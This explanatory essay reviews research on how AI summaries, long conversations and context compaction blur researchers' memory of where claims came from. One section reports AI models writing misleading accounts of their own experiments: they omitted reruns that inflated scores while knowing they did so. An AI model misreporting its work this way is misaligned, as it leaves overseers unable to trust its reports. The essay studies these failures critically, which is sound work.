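### Eighty-four facts from six websites

Metzger and colleagues tested whether people notice, without being asked to, that something they read came from an AI. They told 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz by looking things up online. Participants read short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. They then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the websites. The researchers assigned statements to websites at random, so the content gave no clue to the source. After a short unrelated task, participants took a surprise test on the 84 statements and 42 new ones. For each statement,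 they answered "new" or named the website.

Metzger and colleagues used people's mistakes to estimate how often they remembered the type of source. Suppose someone read on ChatGPT's site that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts. If they forget the site but remember that it was an AI, they may wrongly answer "Gemini", but not "Wikipedia". The more often people remember the type of source, the more of their wrong answers should name another source of that type. Wrong answers can also match the type by chance, so the researchers used a multinomial model to separate memory from guessing.

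People had a .79 chance of recognising a statement. If they had forgotten the particular website, their chance of remembering its type was .00 for AI sites and .12 for human sites. When they had to guess, they chose the two types about equally often. On these estimates, people who recognised a statement would name the right type of site 51% of the time for AI sites and 57% for human ones, compared with 50% by chance.

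The difference between the estimates for AI sources (.00, standard error .06) and human sources (.12, standard error .05) could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people remember human sources better. Metzger and colleagues also caution that, more basically, participants may have paid no attention to where any of the statements came from, since memory for the specific websites was nearly as bad, at .01 for AI sites and .05 for human ones. In that case, little can be learned from the results about AI in particular. Metzger and colleagues plan a follow-up that makes the sources more noticeable.

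Labels are easy to miss. In the experiment reported in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of the participants who read a text labelled as coming from an AI later said that no source had been given. Of the 159 who said there had been one, 135 correctly named ChatGPT or AI in general, which is about 35% of everyone who read the labelled text.

The researcher almost certainly notices that she is talking to a model while she types questions to it. Her situation is closer to the trivia experiment when she reads a long report that mixes lines from the transcripts with the model's own remarks, because the source is then a small detail beside the content. This difference may also explain why Metzger's participants remembered almost nothing about sources within a single session, whereas Zindulka's remembered a good deal after a week. Metzger's participants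 had only read a screenshot, while Zindulka's had typed an idea or copied it from a chat window.

### Supplied evidence and a chatbot's reply

Two less prominent projects come closer to testing an original document against a model's account of it. In the two experiments in *When Hallucinations Travel*, people reviewed standard information about medicines, received a reply from an AI and then chose a medicine. The researchers varied how inaccurate the reply was. In one experiment, with 295 people, less accurate replies changed how participants understood a risk and made them more confused about where information had come from. This confusion was greatest when the reply contained an invented causal explanation.

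In the other experiment, 242 people talked through their decisions aloud. After worse replies, they used more of the false content, evaluated it less critically and relied less on the original information. When they later recalled the conversation, they reasoned less about where things had come from.

Unlike the others, these experiments gave people evidence, had an AI make further claims about the same subject, and required them to reach a conclusion. However, the confusion about sources may not have caused the change in their reasoning, because a false reply could produce each separately. The greater confusion over the invented explanation should still worry the researcher. Her transcripts show what an agent did but seldom why, and a model's explanation of why can easily join several things she really saw into one memory.

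In their master's thesis, *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, Profeti and Pinzauti (2026) had 24 people read three articles with AI-generated summaries that contained planted errors. Twelve received the summaries as paragraphs and twelve as bullet points. A multiple-choice test on each article offered two false answers based on the planted errors. Readers of the bullet points chose an average of 1.06 of the two, compared with 0.58 for readers of the paragraphs.

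The thesis reports this as an odds ratio of 5.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.63 to 21.5. The averages imply a ratio of only about 2.8. The larger figure comes from a model that adjusts for differences between participants, and its wide interval shows how imprecise an estimate from 24 people is. Profeti and Pinzauti attribute the extra errors to weaker memory for sources, on the theory that separate bullet points lose their connection to where they came from. But participants had to judge what was true, not recall where they had read it, so someone could choose the false answer while remembering that it came from the summary.

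### A finding rewritten in the researcher's notes

On Wednesday the model tells the researcher that the agent usually checks a file before editing it. She writes in her notes, "looks before it leaps, mostly". The following week she reads the note and has to decide where the finding came from. Her situation seems similar to the combination in which Zindulka's participants did worst, because the content came from an AI, the words are hers and a week has passed.

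The comparison is reasonable because she, like the participants, sees only her own sentence, without the AI text that led to it. The participants claimed most of the AI's ideas after writing just one short sentence about each. She may rework a note several times, and when people work with each other, improving someone else's idea makes them more likely to claim it. Zindulka and colleagues suspect that summarising and paraphrasing would blur sources more than their own task did, and that people who had an AI search through documents would have no memory of looking through them. They tested neither possibility, and they expect tasks that demand a lot of personal reasoning to leave clearer memories of who did what.

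The main objection is that the participants were choosing between themselves and the AI, whereas the researcher is choosing between the transcripts and the model. The participants' own wording misled them because it seemed to show that the idea was theirs. The researcher would put a finding from either source into her own words, so her wording is about equally likely with both (a likelihood ratio of about 1). It should leave her unsure of the source but not make her favour the transcripts. Her idea of what research notes usually contain might do that, but the experiment didn't measure it.

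Some of the participants' apparent errors may have been correct. In the AI condition they couldn't type an answer, so anyone who already had an idea had to get the chatbot to write it before they could paste it in. Many of the ideas were obvious enough for this to be likely. One participant's suggestion for sharing the work on a group essay was "each writes a paragraph". Someone who thought of an idea like that before copying it from the chatbot had some right to call it their own, but the study would count that as an error. The researcher could likewise have thought of a hypothesis before the model wrote it, but not of a fact about a run she never opened.

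The comparison is therefore strongest for her hypotheses. She may well come to think of the model's explanation as her own after writing it up. The 62% cannot be used to estimate how often she would mistake the model's findings for her own observations. But rewriting removes a clue to the source of evidence too. If she had pasted in the model's sentence, she might have recognised its style a week later.

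A small change to the experiment would test this. Participants would learn some facts from documents and others from a chatbot's summaries. In their notes, they would copy half the facts from each source word for word and paraphrase the other half. A week later, they would say whether each fact came from a document, the chatbot or their own reasoning. If paraphrasing causes contamination, participants should misattribute more of the chatbot's facts to the documents when they paraphrased those facts than when they copied them.

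## How model summaries and long conversations introduce errors

Mistaking a model's statement for an observation does the most harm when the statement is wrong, because the researcher then holds a false belief and thinks she saw the evidence for it. The harm therefore depends on how often model summaries differ from the primary artifacts, and in which direction. Most of the errors that researchers have measured make claims broader and firmer than the evidence, so they are less likely to cancel out over 40 transcripts than errors that made the agent look careful as often as careless.

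### Summaries that claim too much

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a result: dropping the quantities from it ("parental warmth is protective"), changing the past tense to the present, and turning it into a recommendation. Such broad claims appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts, and in 80 of its summaries when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies.

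ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while Claude models did so in at most 20%. In summaries of full articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high when a model wrote the summary as when a human expert did.

Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries by their wording, so a summary that says a drug "reduces" pain where the article said "reduced" counts as an overgeneralisation even if the drug works for everyone. The ten models they tested are also old now, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

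Newer models still show this tendency. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible reason. It reports that models rated sweeping scientific statements more highly than laypeople or experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting science, whereas people clearly disliked them.

The newest measurement comes from Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They had seven systems write reports from many documents and took the main conclusions from each report. For each conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion was materially stronger than its sources, and a score of 4 or more means the overstatement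 was severe. The ranges below cover four sets of questions.

| System | Claims materially stronger than their sources | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST (open) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

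In a typical case, the report combined findings about techniques that nobody had tested together. The sources showed that each of three techniques could make a model cheaper to run in some settings, but the report said that using all three "ensures" low delays at any size. Each part had some support, so a reader who checked the citations one at a time could easily miss the problem.

These percentages are rough because a model did the judging. When two people scored 73 of the claims, one agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. If that person was right and the judge missed nothing, the rate for Opus 5.5 would be nearer 30% than 50%. The figures cover only a report's main conclusions, which are easier to overstate than a file name or a date. The researcher's claim about "most runs" is that kind of conclusion.

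Part of the cause is that the agents hadn't read most of the documents they cited. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and for the rest they worked mostly from search results. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone lowered the share nearly as much. The researcher's assistant may likewise answer a question about run 22 after searching the transcripts for a keyword, and its answer may sound the same as if it had read the whole run.

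### Write-ups of a model's own experiments

A model can also overstate its own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new training technique. The best result achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human technique that the models had never seen, but both models' write-ups implied success.

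Both models had rerun almost identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Suppose a useless technique has an even chance of beating the baseline in any one run. Over five runs, it has a 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, chance of beating the baseline at least once. A reader who learns only about the best run will think the technique works. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Yet the transcripts show both models had recognised that rerunning would inflate their scores.

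According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". They described the new techniques in detail but omitted that the techniques did little, already existed, or both. Checking the write-ups sentence by sentence would therefore have found few errors, while reading the transcripts would have revealed the problem.

Newer models did something similar. GPT-6 Astra based its technique on the human one, which was probably in its training data, but its description left this out. The change that Fable 5.1 presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score. These examples come from one task, and the models were describing their own work. An assistant describing another agent's transcripts may be more candid because its own score isn't at stake.

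### How a guess can become a finding

A single summary can be wrong on the day the model writes it. A long conversation adds another kind of error, in which a statement gains authority without gaining any evidence. In the researcher's week, it might go like this:

1. On Wednesday she asks, "It usually looks at the file first, doesn't it?"
2. The model agrees and restates her guess as "the agent generally verifies files before editing".
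3. Overnight the conversation grows too long, and the software compacts it. The summary lists file checking among the established results.
4. On Friday she asks for the main findings. The model includes file checking, and she takes this as confirmation of what she already thought.

The evidence for this sequence comes from separate studies of its parts, most of which used tasks unlike hers.

The way she asks the question can affect the answer. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that overstatement was more pronounced when a question presupposed a choice, such as which of two methods "appears more promising and why". The agent picked a side and dropped the qualifications that would have weakened its case. They noticed this while reading reports, not in a controlled comparison, but it suggests that "how often does it look first?" is a safer question than "doesn't it?"

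A correction may not fully remove the influence of a guess made earlier in the conversation. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) argues that a model can acknowledge the right evidence and still give an answer shaped by the interpretation it should have dropped. The paper calls this "old-hypothesis contamination". For example, the researcher could tell the model on Thursday that run 5 contained no check, and the model could acknowledge this but still include file checking in Friday's results.

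Models can also become less accurate in general as a conversation gets longer. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models answered questions over dialogues of up to 100 turns. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Even in dialogues where the questions never became harder, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history, compared with 82% to 86% when the models had a verified summary instead.

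A drop this steep can't be typical of all long work, since agents now run for hours on a single task. The comparison also shows that replacing a conversation with a summary can help a lot if the summary is correct. In ordinary compaction, the model writes the summary, and usually nobody checks it.

### Who said what

To record the file check as the researcher's guess, the model has to keep track of who suggested it. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* tested this ability in six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. Each model worked through pairs of words in which either the experimenter or the model itself supplied the second word. The model then had to say who had supplied each one.

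The models always recognised their own words when the question came straight after the word. When it came after a block of 10 or 20 pairs, they correctly identified 76% of the supplied words but credited the user with about 62% of their own. Most of the models could hardly tell the two apart and favoured the answer "external", although Llama 3.3 70B did much better. After the delay, a model's confidence also barely predicted whether its answer was right.

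Telling the models whether each answer was right evened out the two scores at about 57%. It also made some models worse at copying the supplied words, and one began to give systematically reversed answers.

However, the experiment used single words and tested no frontier models. Larger models may do much better, and a claim about file checks is more distinctive than a word in a list.

### What compaction keeps

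The software that runs a conversation labels each message as the user's or the model's, so a model can in principle look back and see who said what. Compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary, can make this impossible. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the agent then sends the model only the compacted version, so the model no longer receives anything the summary left out.

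A model can recover information lost in compaction if it is also stored in a file. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that an agent's goal and progress survive because it can read its files again. Rules that exist only in the conversation disappear if the summary omits them. The researcher's transcripts are files, so the model can reopen run 17 after compaction. But only the conversation records that "it usually looks first" began as her guess, so that fact is also lost if the summary omits it.

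Compaction can help models finish tasks. In a test by its makers, *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) raised the share of software tasks that a mid-sized model solved in long sessions from 41% to 53%. The gain vanished under a 45-minute time limit, because writing each summary took almost three minutes. Even when a summary is good enough for finishing a task, it may not preserve who said what.

Heavy compaction doesn't necessarily make a model invent things. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, then compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length. When asked about 20 of the facts, the model got 8 right, said it no longer had the other 12, and gave no wrong answers. Twenty questions can't rule out a modest error rate, because a model that was wrong 14% of the time would make no errors in about one in 20 of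 these tests. The 2,000 items were also all plain facts, so the test couldn't show what happens to doubtful claims.

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether a model keeps the doubt attached to a claim when it compresses the claim into a short memory along with other notes. Each of the 60 claims came with a remark about its status, such as "(unconfirmed)". When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight notes into 25 words, it dropped 52% of the claims, kept 21% with their doubt intact and stored 28% as plain fact. More than half of the surviving claims had lost their qualification. When the status was in its own labelled field, the model kept 44% of the claims with their doubt and stored 11% as plain fact.

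The loss depended on how tight the limit was. In an earlier trial with looser limits, the strongest model kept every qualification. Three words per note is an extreme limit for a summary of an afternoon's work, but a summary of a week-long conversation may give a passing remark no more than that. Summaries are also hard to predict for any one conversation. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that both the length and the content of summaries became less stable as the conversations grew.

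### Summaries of summaries

Over a week, the software may compact the same conversation many times, with each new summary building on the last. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied a similar process in agents that write down lessons from past tasks and keep revising them. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 visual puzzles without any notes. It was then given the correct solutions and revised its notes after each puzzle. After repeated rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the share it failed.) Writing the notes in one pass over all the puzzles did not cause this drop.

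The fall from 100% is partly due to choosing puzzles the model had already solved, because it won't repeat every lucky success. A larger test, with ten runs on 33 puzzles, avoids this problem. Average accuracy in that test fell from 55.1% after one round of rewriting to 38.5% after ten rounds.

Newer models show a milder version of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues let four of them manage their own notes over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, peaked at 80% with them, and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%, so its notes still helped. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost all their gains.

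These notes were advice on solving puzzles, not claims about what a record contains, but one cause of the decline would apply to both. The models dropped the conditions under which a lesson held, much as they do when they summarise a medical trial. "In the runs with version conflicts, it checked first" could lose its opening words in the same way, and a model could then restore them only by going back to the transcripts.

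### When the model reads its own notes

An unqualified statement in a model's notes affects what the model does next. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two commercial memory tools, mem0 and LangMem, which extracted facts from conversations for an agent to use later. In one test, someone said early in the conversation that a colleague, Alice, was an administrator. Alice later lost that role, but the conversation never mentioned it. Both tools stored her administrator role as a fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of later requests with one tool and 75% with the other. When the conversation included the correction, the tools recorded it and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests.

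This last result is more encouraging than that of *Clarification Is Not Correction*, but both may be right, because an explicit reversal of a simple fact is easier to record than a change in how to interpret a body of evidence. The researcher should therefore be more likely to correct the error by saying "that was only my guess, delete it" than by hinting that run 5 looked different.

Kwon also varied how the false claim about Alice was worded. The unqualified claim led all five models to grant unauthorised access in 81% of cases. Adding "a user states" changed the result for only one model, while adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0% and 40%. The models' decisions depended on how certain the claim sounded and depended little on who had made it. If that holds outside this small, artificial test, a compacted summary that correctly attributes the file-check claim to the researcher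 won't protect her unless it also preserves her doubt.

*MemGuard* (2026) includes a category for errors in which a memory system stores an inference as though somebody had stated it. Its example is the entry "User has anxiety disorder", which goes far beyond what the user said. The category doesn't show how common the error is.

### Counting echoes

By Friday the file check may appear in the researcher's question, the model's reply, the compacted summary and a notes file. All four come from her guess, so a careful reader would count them as one source, but a model may not.

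In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested twelve models on web pages about invented subjects. In each of 100 cases, five pages made the same claim, and all ultimately relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. Seven of the models called the claim established in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 5% or fewer. Those five also accepted 79% to 100% of matching claims that had independent records behind them, so they weren't merely being cautious.

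But a model could pass this test by detecting the tentative wording of the original post. Jiao and colleagues therefore rewrote every page in the same neutral style and varied only which pages cited which. The table shows how many of 100 claims each model called established.

| Model | All pages share one source | Pages rest on two independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
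| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Sonnet and Haiku had done almost perfectly when the weak source sounded weak. Without that cue, they accepted most single-source claims. Losing hedges during compaction is therefore more serious than it looks, because for some models the hedge is the only sign that a claim is doubtful.

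A model can also judge a case correctly but fail to carry that judgement into a later step. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak cases. When it later had to answer from only its own written summary, it called 76 of the claims established. Attaching its earlier verdict as a separate label reduced that number to 3. Compaction resembles the version without the label, since the model continues from prose it wrote earlier.

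LaunderBench showed the models which page cited which, but a conversation has no such links between a guess and its restatements, which could make the researcher's case harder. But a model that still has the whole conversation has access to the question she asked. The test doesn't show which difference matters more or how often circular sourcing occurs in real research.

### Accuracy and checking

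Many model summaries are accurate, and some are better than what a person would write. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes several earlier studies in which readers preferred models' summaries to human ones and found fewer invented details in them. The paper disputes the finding about invented details. People often add outside information on purpose to give context, while models more often make it up, and the earlier studies counted both as errors.

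A model may also catch what a tired reader misses. Someone who has read 11 transcripts may skim the twelfth, and an assistant told to look for exceptions could point her to the missing check in run 5. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the evidence that their support and sceptic agents had collected, and the models' revised reports gained 4.4 and 12 points on a scoring scheme written by experts. This supports the idea only indirectly, because the agents were improving another model's draft rather than a person's reading.

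Readers can't easily tell which summaries to trust. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed abstracts of machine-learning papers to 69 people with relevant training, who couldn't reliably identify the ones a model had written or edited, though they felt confident about their answers. The participants rated human-written abstracts that a model had edited highest for clarity and trustworthiness, and abstracts that a model had written from scratch lowest. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and dated, so a current model might write and edit abstracts better.

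More accurate models will make fewer errors, but people may also check them less. Suppose the researcher's assistant makes 200 statements in a week and 10% are wrong. If she checks half of them and spots every error in those she checks, 10 errors remain on average. If a better model is wrong 2% of the time and she checks only a tenth of its statements, an average of 3.6 errors remain, which is still fewer than before.

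The result reverses if she used to check very carefully. If she had checked 90% of the first model's statements, only two errors would have remained. If she trusts the better model enough to check nothing, all four of its errors remain. In general, when errors become five times rarer, she can end up with more of them only if she used to catch over 80%. Better models are therefore most likely to leave more errors for the researchers who used to check most carefully, if they start checking less.

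Each statement she doesn't check is one she knows only from the model, so the less she checks, the more chances she has to misremember a summary as her own observation. Counting errors misses this problem, because it can happen even when the summary is true. Measuring summaries also can't show how much less people check as models improve, because that depends on their habits. Akpinar and colleagues came closer by measuring readers' trust, but they didn't test whether that trust stopped anyone from opening the paper.

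## Studies of researchers working with AI tools

Working researchers know their field and have a reputation to protect, so they may handle a model's statements more carefully than people who watch a robbery video for an experiment. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), Gautam, Choi and two colleagues observed 15 researchers as they searched and summarised scientific literature with AI.

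### Fifteen researchers thinking aloud

The participants were mostly doctoral students, from fields as different as astrophysics and labour history. Each spent 60 to 90 minutes on a video call, thinking aloud as they worked through five tasks. They first explored a paper close to their own field with an AI tool of their choice. Next they looked for lines of research with Research Rabbit, which finds related papers through citation networks, and followed one of them up with Elicit, which uses language models to extract and summarise findings. They then judged summaries or outlines that Elicit had written, and finally discussed how such tools might fit into their own projects.

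Nine of the 15 participants worried that they couldn't tell where the tools got their material. A doctoral student in library science didn't know how many databases one tool searched, and said this ruled the tool out for some studies because "you cannot report with certainty the sources or the data". Another participant couldn't work out why a tool added some papers after a search and not others.

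Seven participants raised the problem of invented or badly sourced content. A professor who studies misinformation called one output "absolutely not a correct citation" and complained that it took sentences "from here and there". Gautam and Choi describe two such faults. In *attribution displacement*, a tool reports something correctly but credits it to the wrong source or to none. In *synthetic blending*, it mixes false details with properly cited ones.

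Attribution displacement resembles source misattribution, but the tool makes the mistake, so a researcher who perfectly remembered what she read would still have the wrong source. Blending could distort her memory more directly. If she checks two sentences of a paragraph and finds them sound, she may later remember having checked the whole paragraph.

Seven participants also noticed that the tools sounded sure whether or not a clear answer existed. Gautam and Choi conclude that this makes it harder to see which statements need the most scrutiny. That is plausible, because a tone that never varies doesn't help people tell true statements from false ones, but their evidence is thin. The participants they quote complain that a tool left out what mattered, or that it answered every question even when the answer wasn't relevant, and neither complaint is really about tone. The study didn't vary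 the wording of any statement or count how many confident errors people accepted.

### How they coped

All 15 relied partly on reputation, such as a familiar author, a high citation count or a respected journal. Reputation helps people decide which papers to read, but it doesn't show whether a tool has summarised a paper faithfully. It would be no use to the researcher with 40 transcripts, because they have no authors she could recognise.

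Eight participants checked names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes more than once. One preferred to read the abstract first, to check that the tool wasn't inventing things or taking them out of context, "because it did happen". Another pointed out that a citation can be real but unrelated to the subject. In their discussion, Gautam and Choi write that participants consistently checked each AI output, but their own count of eight doesn't support a claim that strong.

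Ten participants kept AI away from their central scientific judgements and used it for tasks they considered peripheral. But those tasks included summarising large bodies of literature and getting an overview of a field, which is how a model's statements enter a researcher's memory. The misinformation professor didn't use AI to form hypotheses or find sources, only for "very trivial, minor things that can support my arguments", but things that support an argument are evidence. The claim that an agent usually checks its files would also have seemed minor when the model made it on Wednesday.

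One participant used AI for a general overview before reading the papers. This may be the safer order if the road-sign result of Wiechert and colleagues holds up, but it still leaves a person with two similar sources for the same claim.

Each participant was observed once and never given a memory test, so the study can't show what they remembered afterwards. Thinking aloud may also have made them more careful than usual. Gautam and Choi acknowledge that putting a judgement into words can change it, and Lindsay and Johnson found that asking people about sources could prevent errors. The counts are also rough, because even if the 15 participants had been a random sample, seven out of 15 would be compatible with anything from about a fifth to nearly three-quarters of all researchers. The study shows that participants worried about sources, but not how well their precautions worked, because nobody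 measured how many false statements they missed.

Gautam and Choi could have come close to the missing study with fairly little extra work. They had recorded the sessions, so they could have checked which papers each participant opened and what each tool wrote. A week after the sessions, they could have asked the participants which statements they had read in a paper and which in a summary.

### Whether the text reveals its source

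Akpinar and colleagues found that readers couldn't reliably recognise model-written text in abstracts. Thirty-three readers guessed whether each abstract was written by a person, written by a model, or written by a person and edited by a model. They were right about 35 of 98 abstracts, and random guessing would have got about 33 right. Researchers may therefore not be able to rely on recognising model-written text to tell where a claim came from.

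They were especially bad at spotting text that came entirely from the model. They recognised only three of 33 such abstracts and thought that a person had written 20 of them without help, while they correctly identified 14 of the 32 human abstracts. They therefore judged the model's abstracts to be human more often (61%) than they did the human ones (44%), a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. With so few abstracts, the true ratio could easily be 1, but it is unlikely to be high enough to be useful.

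Some participants misjudged abstracts because they had mistaken assumptions about how models write. One credited a model's abstract to "a well educated researcher", while another took the complicated phrasing of a human abstract as a sign of AI. Text from better models than the small one in this study may be even harder to recognise.

Knowing the source also changed what people preferred. When participants saw all three versions of an abstract, 55% of those who knew the source of each version chose the one a model had edited, while those who didn't know had no reliable preference. A reader who prefers an edited summary may therefore be responding partly to knowing its source.

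These participants had the text in front of them, while someone recalling a claim a week later has less information to work with. The result applies best to researchers who work with published papers, because abstracts and model summaries of papers are both short, polished prose, unlike raw transcripts.

### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eyelid condition called bixonimania to show her students how false information gets into language models. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team put out two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review.

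One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial in which blue light turned people's eyelids pink. It states that the trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals" and credits its funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser".

Chatbots soon described the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it. Some of these answers were to questions that already named the disease. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she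 ruled those out and mentioned blue light.

She explains the project in terms of the web pages that companies use to train their models. But the blue-light preprint went online on 6 May, so the April answers can't have come from it. They may have drawn on the blog posts or the other preprint, but a few weeks is very little time to train and release a model, so a live web search seems likelier than training. Either way, this step shows software repeating an unreliable source and doesn't involve human memory.

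In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. In a passage about screen time, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure" and cited the blue-light preprint.

Banchhor and colleagues can't have carefully read the preprint they cited. It describes its participants three times as made up, though it doesn't contain the sentence "This entire paper is made up", which press reports often quote. Even the abstract should have troubled a dermatologist, because it refers to Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, although the real scale has six numbered types, and to blue light of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. The preprint's title ends with the words "an r-BS design", and Banchhor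 and colleagues copied it into their reference list.

This is clear evidence of relying on a source without checking it, but not necessarily of relying on AI. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that academics increasingly use AI without reading what it cites. That may have happened here, but the paper doesn't say how its authors found the preprint, and they could have found it with an ordinary search engine.

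This case would be evidence contamination only if one of the authors had learned about bixonimania from a model and later believed they had read about it in the preprint. Nothing in the paper supports that or rules it out. The false claim had little effect on the study, because the authors didn't diagnose any of their 250 patients with bixonimania.

Osmanovic Thunström says the citation then made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. She gives no before-and-after comparison, but the effect is plausible. The journal article had no evidence of its own, so a model that counted it and the preprint as two sources would make the mistake that Jiao and colleagues tested for. Preprints.org withdrew the preprint, which it lists under Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), in April 2026 for "fabricated and non-authentic content". Legal Insurrection's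 *Bixonimania* (2026), an article on an opinion site, reports that the journal also retracted the paper by Banchhor and colleagues.

### First-person accounts

Some researchers have given anecdotal accounts of being misled by an AI tool. The accounts below involve errors they missed, not false memories.

In a Chinese-language interview by 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, described missing a false reference that a chatbot had added to a commentary. Topaz had used the chatbot to polish the commentary for a journal and had checked every citation, knowing that models invent references. An editor then questioned one of the citations, which was to a paper that didn't exist.

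It is unclear from the account when the false reference appeared. If the chatbot added it during a later round of editing, Topaz could have correctly remembered checking an earlier version and still been wrong about the final text. The researcher could make the same mistake with a report that her model keeps revising.

The incident led Topaz to organise a survey of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. These figures suggest that many authors don't check their references, but they can't show what any author remembered reading.

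Gautam and Choi's participants told similar stories. One recalled that when she told ChatGPT a citation it had just supplied didn't exist, it apologised and offered more references. She had noticed the error at once and knew it came from ChatGPT, so her memory was not at fault.

Anecdotes are a poor way to find out how common contamination is. People who misremember a model's statement as their own observation can report the mistake only if they later discover it, and they have little reason to look for it. Reports would be scarce if contamination were rare, but also if it were common and people seldom noticed.

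### Illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI tools could lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. Scientists can have this illusion even when they remember which statements came from a model.

Their argument begins with the reasons scientists want these tools. Researchers have too little time and attention and worry about their own biases, so they hope AI will read the literature for them, stand in for human participants, analyse data too large or complex for people, and judge papers more fairly than human reviewers do.

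The second premise, a psychological one, is that people depend on knowledge that others hold and easily mistake access to it for knowledge of their own. Many people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it, an error psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Messeri and Crockett also think scientists will be inclined to trust AI as a partner in producing knowledge, because it seems more powerful and objective than they are.

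If these premises hold, a scientist could mistake a model's explanation for her own understanding. Messeri and Crockett describe two further illusions. She might think she is considering every hypothesis worth testing when she is considering only those that AI tools can test, or she might think a tool is neutral when it reflects the views of its makers and those in its training data. If many scientists rely on similar tools, they could narrow their whole field's questions and methods without noticing.

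The best reply to Messeri and Crockett's argument is that science has always depended on a division of labour. No physicist understands every part of a particle detector, and most biologists couldn't derive the statistical tests they use. They rely on other people's work because they have good reason to trust it, and science advances faster as a result. If relying on a model creates an illusion of understanding, relying on a colleague should create one too. The important question is whether scientists trust models about as much as they should, which Messeri and Crockett didn't measure because their paper is a theoretical argument.

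The reply rebuts the idea that dependence is harmful in itself. It is weaker against their worry about whole fields, because a thousand copies of one model, unlike a thousand colleagues, may all make the same mistake. It may also weaken as models do more of the work. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Quo Vadis?* that a scientist's role can already shrink to setting an objective, prompting an AI system and supervising it. A scientist in that position has few observations of her own to check the system's claims against.

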